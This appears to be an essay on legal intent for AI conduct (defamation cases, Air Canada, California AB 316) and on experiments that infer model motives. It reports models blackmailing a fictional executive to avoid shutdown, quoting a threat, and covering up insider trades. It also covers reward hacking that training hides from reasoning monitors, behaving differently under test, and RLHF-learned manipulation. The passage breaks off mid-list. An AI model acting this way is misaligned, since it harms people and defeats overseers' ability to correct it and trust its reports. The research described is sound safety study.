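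Other parts of the act fit an intent test less well. One of its stated purposes is to protect people from "reasonably foreseeable risks", but foreseeing a risk is not enough to violate section 552.052. The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. That presumption would matter more under a negligence rule, because a developer can take care in building a chatbot and still intend it to encourage suicide. A more useful provision protects companies that discover a violation through their own testing, which gives them less reason to avoid looking for violations.

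The table applies these rules to three cases. In the first two, the shop's chatbot says "only two left" when the shelves are full. In the third, the provider of the well-being chatbot did not want the harm, but could have foreseen it and took no precautions.

| Rule | False stock claim, unknown to the shop | False stock claim that the manager knows about and keeps | Well-being chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
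| Fraud | Probably not | Probably | No |
| EU consumer law | Yes, if likely to affect the average customer's decision | Yes, on the same condition | Only if it affects a decision about a product or service |
| FTC rule on deception | Yes, if the claim matters to customers' choices | Yes, on the same condition | Only if it misleads users about something that matters to their choices |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No, because the harm is too small | No, because the harm is too small | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
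| Texas, section 552.052 | No | No | No |

### Assigning an intention to a machine's conduct

A shop is usually liable for a salesman who lies to its customers, even if the manager knows nothing about it. If the shop replaces him with a chatbot that says the same thing, it may not be liable for a lie, because lying requires intent and the chatbot may have none. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that people should not be able to reduce their legal duties by replacing a human agent with an AI one. They think current programs lack intentions in the human sense, and they propose handling this with two strategies that courts already use for other purposes.

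The first is to ascribe an intention. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as assault and negligence, people who know that their action is substantially certain to injure someone count as having wanted the injury. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

Ayres and Balkin's second strategy replaces the mental state with an objective standard. For example, a driver is negligent if a reasonable person would have driven more carefully, whatever the driver was thinking. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would require the people who design, maintain and use an AI program to take reasonable care. Under both strategies, people and companies are liable, rather than the program.

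The first strategy goes well beyond the existing rule, because a consequence can be foreseeable without being nearly certain. Suppose one in every thousand of a chatbot's answers contains a false accusation against a real person. The chance that any given answer contains one is only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one answer in 10,000 does is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

The developer can be almost certain that the chatbot will defame somebody, without having a particular victim in mind. If courts presumed that the chatbot intended every foreseeable consequence, they could treat each false accusation as deliberate, even if the developer had done everything possible to reduce the number. The second strategy handles this better, because the court would ask whether the developer had done enough. Ayres and Balkin choose it for defamation, comparing a model that invents crimes to a defectively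 designed product and rejecting the comparison with a reckless journalist.

Ayres and Balkin also consider why US law requires a subjective mental state for some kinds of speech. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant had some awareness of how threatening the messages were, and that recklessness is enough. Justice Elena Kagan explained that otherwise people might censor themselves for fear of misjudging the line or of the cost of a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so this reason does not apply to it.

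A nervous developer might still make the program say less, at its users' expense. Ayres and Balkin answer the point about users by noting that the constitutional standard is generally the same whether we think of speakers' rights or listeners' rights. A newspaper that knowingly lies about a senator can't escape liability just because its readers enjoyed the article. But the same reasoning could also help developers, since a public figure who sues over a chatbot's statement might still have to prove that the developer knew it was false or was reckless. A reasonable-care standard could reassure cautious developers to some extent, but only after courts had settled what reasonable care involves.

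### Five factors for artificial intent

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial". They argue that intent in law has never been a plain description of what goes on in someone's mind. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a man who claimed that he had agreed to sell his farm as a joke had to honour the contract, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Corporations have no minds, but courts convict them of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay therefore want courts to decide, for each legal purpose, whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They propose five factors:

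- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system chooses its own strategies, beyond what anyone told it to do.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its design predictably leads people to trust it or become attached to it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone, including the developer, can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
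- **Deployment context:** whether it operates in a high-risk field such as finance or healthcare, or deals with children and other vulnerable people.

To support the first two, they ran experiments with AI agents. In fifty trials, they introduced a series of problems, and no agent drifted from its objective, even when it had to give up on the task. Some agents under severe constraints switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code, though their instructions didn't suggest this. These results show that agents can pursue an assigned goal flexibly, but a fraud claim would have to show that an agent that misled someone along the way intended to, and the experiments don't establish that.

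Only some of the factors have much to do with intention. The sales bot intends the customer to believe something false and the copying bot doesn't, but they could be equally opaque, equally trusted and used in the same shop. Goal persistence could distinguish them, since only the sales bot would change what it said if its old claim stopped working. Opacity is better described as a reason to make the company explain itself. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts draw adverse inferences against companies that can't explain their systems' behaviour, which would be useful even if we ignored intent.

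Gervais and Nay would reply that they are not trying to discover what the system really intends. They accept that the same system might meet the threshold for intent in tort law but not in criminal law, and consider this an advantage. Ayres and Balkin could ask why the result should be called intent, when a duty of reasonable care would hold the same companies responsible. One practical reason is that a finding of intent can bring heavier damages or allow claims, such as fraud, that negligence can't support. But heavier penalties usually reflect greater blame, and a careful developer does not become more blameworthy because its product is persistent.

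The phrase "metaphysical denial" overstates the disagreement, since both sides would ascribe intentions in some cases and both want liability to fall on humans and companies. Gervais and Nay argue against Gabriel Hallevy's proposal to make AI systems themselves criminally liable, because a system "cannot be punished, deterred, or shamed". They also note that the law has long made keepers liable for dangerous animals without deciding what the animals intend. This comparison seems to favour Ayres and Balkin. Gervais and Nay respond that AI systems, unlike animals, are engineered, so we can trace their conduct to a designer's choices. That is a good reason to hold the designer responsible, but it applies equally to products that have no intentions, such as brakes.

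### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

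*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the judge gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". The ABA Journal reports that Riehl had seen disclaimers warning that ChatGPT might be wrong, and he never published the accusation. The second reason was that Walters failed to prove negligence or actual malice, and the third was that he failed to prove any damage.

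The judge looked for actual malice in OpenAI rather than in ChatGPT. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters had to show that the company knew the statements were false or "was aware of the likelihood" that it was circulating false information. OpenAI therefore won because Walters could not prove fault by the people who built ChatGPT, rather than because ChatGPT lacks a mind.

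Neither academic proposal would obviously have changed the result. Ayres and Balkin want to apply a negligence standard, and Walters lost under that standard too. Gervais and Nay's factors support different conclusions. ChatGPT was opaque, but it was answering a question rather than pursuing its own goal, and its warnings discouraged reliance. The case for treating the accusation as intentional is weak, and an invented summary looks much more like an error than an attempt to harm Walters.

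Ayres and Balkin do differ from the court over disclaimers. They hold that a warning does not excuse a failure to take reasonable care in design. The court gave weight to OpenAI's disclaimers and to standard industry practice, as the legal scholar Goldman (2025) notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. He writes that if disclaimers were always enough, there would be no point in bringing these cases. Goldman also reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination can't have actual malice. That would be too generous as a general rule, because a company might take such steps and still learn that its chatbot keeps repeating a particular falsehood.

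A company's knowledge that its chatbot has made a particular false statement could matter in later cases. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. Claims Journal (2026) reports his allegations that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and gave arguments for executing him. Judge Meghan Adams described the dispute as "a new frontier for defamation law". A company that keeps its chatbot running unchanged after someone reports such statements will find it harder to say that it did not know they were false.

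The Delaware ruling only allows the case to continue, and Starbuck will still have to produce evidence of fault. Volokh and Bambauer's *Can AI Libel You?* describes Delaware's rules at this stage as unusually permissive. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss before he lost, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have an easier case than Walters did. It sued Google in March 2025 because an AI-generated search summary falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts and that the company wants over $100 million. The case returned to state court in January 2026. Wolf River can point to actual losses, which Walters could not, and it may only have to prove negligence if the court doesn't consider it a public figure.

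### "The AI did it by itself"

An Air Canada chatbot gave a grieving customer the wrong rules for a discounted fare, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, so it did not have to decide whether the chatbot had intended anything.

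Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Such a law addresses a problem that Gervais and Nay identify: if courts treat an AI system's behaviour as legally irrelevant, each human involved can use the system's autonomy as an excuse.

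The statute would not have helped Walters, since OpenAI did not need the defence it bars. It would also do little for a customer who sued the shop for fraud. The shop could not say "the chatbot did it by itself", but it could say "we did not know", and the customer would still have to prove knowledge or recklessness. A court could ascribe the chatbot's intention to the shop, as Gervais and Nay might recommend, but the California law doesn't require this. The customer would do better to sue for negligence or under consumer law, where the shop's ignorance is a much weaker defence.

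## Experiments that infer a model's motive

Researchers who want to show that a model misleads people on purpose cannot rely on the model's own account of its reasons, because it may be made up. Instead, they change the model's situation to see whether its behaviour changes, compare its answers in different settings, or examine its internal activity.

### Definitions that mention a goal

*Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, defines strategic deception as attempting to systematically cause a false belief in someone "in order to accomplish some outcome". Apollo adapted this from definitions by Ward, Park and their colleagues. It replaced Ward's "intentionally" with "in order to accomplish some outcome" because it considers the two nearly identical in theory but the second much clearer to determine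 in practice. The new wording still attributes an aim to the model, but experimenters can test for that aim by changing the outcome and seeing whether the deception stops.

The phrase also excludes some dishonest behaviour. A pathological liar who tells incoherent lies to everyone does not deceive strategically. Neither does a model that flatters users only because its training data contained a lot of flattery, unless there is evidence that the flattery serves some goal.

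Apollo reserves the term "deceptive alignment" for models that use strategic deception to pursue goals their designers did not intend. If a company secretly instructs its chatbot to lie to customers for money, the chatbot is not deceptively aligned, because it is doing what its designers want. The remedy in that case is to regulate the company rather than retrain the model. Apollo is most concerned with goals that a model keeps across many contexts, but most experiments on deception use goals provided in the prompt.

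### Deception without an assigned goal

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tried to avoid this by using prompts that give the model no reason to lie. They define deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. They measure the "deliberate attempt" separately from what the model "considers false".

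Wu and colleagues tested 16 models with a logic puzzle. The model reads a shuffled list of facts, such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", and has to say whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. Contact runs in one direction only, and nobody can contact anyone unless the facts imply it. Some puzzles have a complete chain, and others are missing one link. The puzzles had between 3 and 80 names, with 1,000 questions for each type and length.

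In its basic form, the deceptive intention score is

ρ = log [P("yes" to a complete chain) / P("no" to a broken chain)]

so it measures whether a model is better at one kind of puzzle than the other. If it gets 90% of the complete chains right but only 45% of the broken ones, ρ is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means that the model tends to invent links, and a negative score means that it tends to deny them. To cancel out any general preference for the word "yes", the researchers also asked each question in reverse ("cannot contact") and combined the results.

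The deceptive behaviour score is the probability that a model wrongly answers that a broken chain is complete and then, in the same conversation, correctly answers a shorter, easier question about the same missing link. Wu and colleagues treat the second answer as the model's belief and the first as its statement. They borrow this approach from psychology, on the grounds that people are more likely to answer simple questions truthfully.

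In most models, both scores rose with the number of names, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other (the rank correlation was above 0.69). Stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro began contradicting themselves at 20 names, and the smaller phi-4 at five. Of the four models that Wu and colleagues examined most closely, OpenAI's o3-mini consistently leaned towards denying links, while the other three leaned towards inventing them. Wu and colleagues conclude that this is deception rather than simple error.

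An explanation that involves no intent to mislead fits the scores equally well. A model might handle long lists with a shortcut, answering "yes" if most of the names seem to connect. It would get the complete chains right and the broken ones wrong, which would give it a high intention score. It would then get the short question right because there is less to search, which would give it a high behaviour score. Both scores would rise as the lists get longer.

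Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the intention score can't distinguish a lie from a consistent hallucination, and that the behaviour score can't distinguish a lie from guessing. Combining the scores rules out those two explanations, but not a shortcut that fails only on hard questions. Shkolnikov makes a similar objection and adds that nobody has shown how misleading the user would benefit the model. When Wu and colleagues told two models that the user had a "strong intuition" that a path existed, the intention score moved towards inventing links, but the behaviour score barely changed. This result counts against their interpretation, because a reason to lie should have raised the behaviour score if it measured lying.

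### An insider trade and a threat

Other researchers give the model an explicit goal and watch what it does to achieve it. In an early experiment, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager for a fictional firm. GPT-4's manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter, and another employee passed on an inside tip. Nobody told GPT-4 to lie, but it sometimes traded on the tip and then hid this from its manager, having written in its reasoning, "I can't admit to acting on insider information". Scheurer and colleagues presented this as proof that such behaviour can occur, and drew no conclusion about how often it would.

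How often a model makes the trade depends heavily on the set-up. According to Shkolnikov, GPT-4's rate changed substantially as its instructions ranged from permissive to strongly discouraging. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) later built 149 variants of the scenario for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which refused most of them.

The best-known tests of this kind are from 2025. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models in the role of "Alex", an AI that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The model reads emails showing that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the model shut down and replaced. In the main version, the model's instructions also tell it to serve American interests, while the company is turning towards a "global perspective". In a similar test, Claude Opus 4 threatened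 to send details of the affair to the executive's wife and the board, and added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

For seven of the models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which the model attempted blackmail. In the replacement-only version, the instructions set no goal, and the emails describe the new system as having the same priorities as the old one.

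| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. This is close to Ward and colleagues' test for intention, in which an investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent still acts. The result suggests that the models were responding to the conflict or the threat of replacement, rather than blackmailing whenever they came across a secret. GPT-4.1 blackmailed only when it was assigned a goal, while Claude Opus 4 usually did so even without one.

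The rates don't measure how often models would blackmail people at work. Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. It also made other options seem unavailable, for example by implying that the rest of the board was unreachable and that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. When Anthropic published the research, it knew of no such case in real use.

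A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it stated that it was in an evaluation. This difference could mean that the tests understate the danger, but the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so whatever led it to state that the situation was real may also have led it to attempt blackmail.

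*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on newer models that handles this better, because the researcher controlled what the model was told. It measured cheating on a task rather than blackmail. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a low blackmail rate in a new model could mean that it behaves better or just that it is better at recognising tests.

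### Whether the threat is coercion

Kyle is fictional, so the models coerced nobody. Suppose that a real executive had received Claude Opus 4's message and cancelled the shutdown.

Under an act-based definition, the message is clearly a threat because it names a penalty and a condition. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 sent a less blunt message, telling Kyle that the next seven minutes would determine whether they handled the matter professionally. The model noted in its reasoning that this preserved "plausible deniability". A rule against only explicit threats would miss this message. In another run, the same model posed as an automated security alert and wrote to Kyle's wife about the affair. That message was deceptive and cruel, but it was not coercion because it contained no demand.

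Under an effect-based definition, whether the message is coercive depends on the executive's situation. It is coercive if exposure would ruin him, leaving him no acceptable alternative to complying, but not if his wife already knows and he can ignore it. Wertheimer's account also requires that the proposal be wrong to make. This one meets that condition, since a company's executive is surely entitled to replace its software without having his private life exposed.

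Nozick's conditions require the model to know that it is making a threat and to make it in order to stop the shutdown. In their reasoning, the models often described the affair as leverage, and in some runs they called using it unethical. This reasoning and the control condition are good evidence of intention for anyone who thinks an intention is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour, but they will not persuade someone who thinks the model was only writing a part for a character called Alex.

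The function-based definition worked well for Ines's frozen account but works badly here. It depends on whether threats of this kind persist because people give in to them, but each run gave the model only one chance to make a threat and no reply from Kyle. Unless training rewarded similar threats, they have no history of success that could explain them. A defender of the definition could say that a more general habit of exploiting an opponent's weak point has such a history, as a con artist's planning does, but this is a guess without evidence from training.

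### Whether the prompt supplied the motive

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, was making sentences. When he went through the recordings systematically, he found the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers' prompts can likewise lead models to produce the behaviour the researchers are looking for.

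Critics point out that many experiments give a model one goal and then hint that it should follow another. Suppose we tell a model to recommend one dessert, but also that a different dessert is better, and the model wavers between them. Nobody would worry about this. Yet an experiment in which a model wavers between finishing its task and shutting down has the same structure, and people cite it as evidence of a threat to humanity. In another study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers on dangerous topics, and the models did. This shows that models can underperform deliberately in some sense, but it is also what we would expect from a model that follows instructions.

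Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing". They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, but whose performance reveals little about what he wants or how he behaves offstage.

The complaint about missing controls is fair to much of this research but less fair to the blackmail tests, which had a control condition. The complaint about contrived scenarios is harder to answer. Even in the version with no assigned goal, the emails contain a deadline, a secret and a man with something to lose, so a reader can easily guess that blackmail comes next. The control shows that these details produced the threat, but not whether the model was trying to avoid replacement or just continuing the story. An experiment could test this by keeping the same details but making the blackmail useless, for instance by stating that Kyle can no longer stop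 the shutdown. If the model still sent the threat, it would probably be continuing the story.

Researchers can also change a model's beliefs through training instead of the prompt. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) explains how Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in 2026. They trained models on invented documents describing the preferences of the system that grades them and of some other authority, such as the users or the law. They then tracked whom the models tried to please at different stages of reinforcement learning. If a model's choices follow its beliefs about the grader, that is evidence that it cares about the grade and not the task. The effect did not appear when vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, so it may depend on how a developer trains a model.

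### Four ways to misread a false answer

Shkolnikov's coin-tossing program seems to cover up its trades without having any motive. He uses it to introduce four mistakes researchers make when interpreting models, and he tested for each mistake in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

The game in which a model picks a secret number illustrates deferred commitment, the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. When Shkolnikov ran a version with ten options, the models' answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that answer a probability of about 99.9%. They could therefore keep track of a secret choice when there was one, which suggests that they had not made one in the first version.

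Selection misattribution means assuming that a model preferred whatever it happened to produce. In one test, Gemma and Qwen read an equipment log with seven warnings and had to say whether there were more than five. The sampling procedure allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, which could happen even when the model favoured the true answer. Such chance outputs are a good reason to distrust a single striking transcript, but chance can hardly explain why Claude Opus 4 wrote a threat in 96 of 100 runs.

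Even when a model prefers a false answer, its reasons may be unrelated to the answer's effect on anyone. Shkolnikov uses the term "utility misattribution" for overlooking this possibility. To test for it, he reused the insider-trading scenario. A trading system called Alpha has acted on a secret tip, and someone asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, the manager, Amy, knows only what Alpha's report tells her. In the other, she already knows about the tip. With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy didn't know about the tip than when she did.

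This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's false statements can depend on whether they would mislead someone. But the effect for Gemma was 59 points when the question was framed positively and only 8 when it was framed negatively. The sentence explaining that Amy knows about the tip also repeats that the tip reached Alpha early, and this repetition could by itself make a truthful answer more likely. A follow-up on the wording was inconclusive.

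Shkolnikov also told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise quarterly returns. For Gemma, this raised concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits and by 3 points when it forfeited them. A model actually pursuing profit should have concealed less in the second case. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the instruction worked partly by making Alpha sound like the sort of trader who hides things, which fits the actor analogy.

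Emergence misattribution is the mistake of assuming that a model came up with a deceptive strategy by itself. Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave Alpha a goal and a reason to hide the tip with prompts that also told it to credit the trade to public analysis. Adding this instruction raised concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. An experiment that includes the tactic in the prompt will therefore greatly exaggerate what the model would do unaided.

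Shkolnikov goes further and argues that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective that belongs to the model itself, because training and prompts can explain everything the model does. This standard is very strict. Upbringing and circumstances may also explain everything a swindler does, but we can decide that he deceived someone without asking where his greed came from. None of the usual definitions of deception or coercion requires the aim to originate with the wrongdoer, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows someone else to provide it.

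### Danger without a motive of its own

The natural reply to these critics is that the conduct is dangerous whatever its source. An email exposing an affair does the same damage even if the model that sent it was playing a role. A role-playing model is also more dangerous than an actor in one respect, because an actor knows when the play is over, while a model connected to a real email account may go on playing the part. Shkolnikov largely agrees, and considers the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents strong evidence of a risk to human control, though not of malice.

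The reply shows that we should take precautions, but a scenario designed to produce blackmail can't show how strict they should be. To decide that, we need to know how models behave in ordinary conditions. The remedy also depends on the cause. If the cause is an assigned goal, as it seems to be for GPT-4.1, the company using the model can change its instructions, but this may not be enough if the cause is training. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 three prohibitions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

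### Comparing statements with beliefs

On the traditional definition, a deceiver has to believe that what it conveys is false. Researchers can look for this belief by asking a model the same question in two settings. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model correctly answers that Intel developed the first commercial microprocessor. When the user adds that they have always been loyal to AMD, Intel's rival, the model answers AMD. The MASK benchmark uses a similar method, with prompts that put the model under pressure.

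A changed answer shows that the model was able to give the true one, which rules out simple ignorance, but it doesn't show why the answer changed. The model may have been trying to please the user, or the mention of AMD may just have made that name more probable. The second question also changes the model's state, so the second answer may not show what the model "believed" when it gave the first.

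A safer test gives the model the relevant fact. A researcher could give the shop's chatbot a stock list showing 400 kettles, ask as the manager how many there are, and then ask as a customer. If it tells the manager 400 and the customer two, an out-of-date list can't explain the difference. The researcher would still have to find out whether it said "two" to get a sale or because sales conversations usually go that way.

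Sometimes the model's own work provides the record. Grading software flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that the researcher, peralice, at first suspected a bug in the grader. On closer inspection, peralice found that the numbers in the model's descriptions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the differences were material.

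### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a simple program that learns to predict something from a model's internal activity, such as whether the statement the model is reading is true. If a probe could reliably detect what a model takes to be true, researchers could flag any of the model's statements that contradicted it. Early probes seemed to do this, and one team claimed that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying".

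The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that these probes failed to generalise properly. They also argued, as Williams and colleagues explain, that information inside a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it to produce suitable behaviour. A library, for example, contains the information that Paris is in France without believing it. Later researchers responded by building better datasets and by altering models' internal patterns to check whether their answers changed. Herrmann and Levinstein now treat belief as a matter of degree, which depends on how fully a model's representations meet four criteria.

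A probe for truth would still not reveal the motive, since a model might represent a statement as false and make it for many reasons. DeLeeuw and colleagues looked for deception more directly. They placed each model in the middle of a party game as the secret leader of one team, just as the other players demanded to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once. Players win such a game by lying, so these lies are weak evidence of the models' motives elsewhere, but they gave the researchers clear cases to examine.

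They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activity into thousands of features, which another model labels automatically. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while the models lied. Turning more than a hundred such features up or down did not stop a Llama model from lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. An inactive deception feature is therefore poor evidence that a model is being honest. The label may be wrong, or lying may depend on activity spread over many features.

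DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with insider trading, where overall patterns of activity separated the responses that made the trade from those that refused. But a model can make an illegal trade and report it honestly, so separating trades from refusals does not identify deception. The features that best distinguished the two groups had labels such as "financial trading transactions", which suggests they tracked the subject of the text. The samples were small, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

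### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and much of the evidence about their motives comes from this written reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls it a boon for safety research but examines whether it is faithful. Summerfield and colleagues describe one test of this kind, in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the answer, but the models' reasoning mentioned it only 20–30% of the time.

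A model may also write down a motive that didn't produce its behaviour. When it writes that blackmail is its best option, the sentence may describe the process that led to the threat, or it may just continue the story. The written motive is stronger evidence if changing the supposed motive changes the behaviour, as it did in Anthropic's control condition.

Training can make the notes even less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model was prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During the run, its use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded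 that the problem was going away.

Features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

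Training made the incriminating words less likely but left the shortcuts in place, and this could happen without the model deciding to hide anything. Similarly, if the developer of the shop's chatbot penalised any reasoning about misleading customers, the chatbot might keep telling them that there were "only two left" while its records contained no trace of a motive.

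## Experiments that measure effects on people

Researchers can measure how a model's answers affect people by comparing what people believe or choose with and without those answers. They don't need to settle whether the model has intentions, but they do need a way to tell a harmful change of mind from a good one.

### Training on approval

In 2024, two groups showed that a model trained to win approval could learn to mislead people without anyone intending it to. Their models were very small by today's standards, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the experimental designs are still useful.

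Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on two tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge whether the results were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

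Training hardly made the model more accurate, but the judges approved of its work more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that the judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs. The judges spent at least as long on the trained model's work, so laziness doesn't explain the increase.

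The trained model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Its programs became harder to read, so the judges relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Training had rewarded roughly this behavior, because a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less.

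They call the misleading behaviour "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. The results don't show whether the model intended it, since a tangled program that passes easy tests earns the same reward whether or not the model represents anyone checking it. One type of probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but in this experiment it did little better than guessing.

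Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the booking software failed but the user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to say it had made the booking. When the researchers filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful, the trained model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

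In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It then scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

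The model's private reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues decline to infer an intention from this, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. The function-based definition does not require that inference, because it depends on why a behavior became more common, and the encouragement became more common because it won approval from susceptible users. Those users were simulated by programs, so the experiment shows what training can reward but doesn't establish how real people would respond. The researchers reply that the danger requires only a small minority of real users to give similar approval.

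*Machine Bullshit* (2025) draws on Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth. Its definition of bullshit includes an intention to manipulate beliefs, but its "Bullshit Index" measures only indifference. The paper compares models' scores before and after training on human feedback, and also checks their output for empty rhetoric and claims made without evidence. Measuring indifference makes sense for a system whose aims are in doubt, but a high score can't show that anyone was misled, since a program that writes horoscopes would presumably score high even if no reader believed them.

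### Nine experiments on manipulation

Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing people by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. "Deliberately" makes this an intent-based definition, but the researchers did not try to measure intention. They measured process harm by how often the model used manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

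There was one experiment in each country on each of three subjects: public policy, investment and health. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, for instance on whether the police should use live facial recognition, or how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. They then learned more in one of three ways:

- Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one option using specific manipulative tactics.
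- Some talked to the same model with the same kind of hidden goal, but with no instruction to manipulate and a warning not to deceive or invent information.
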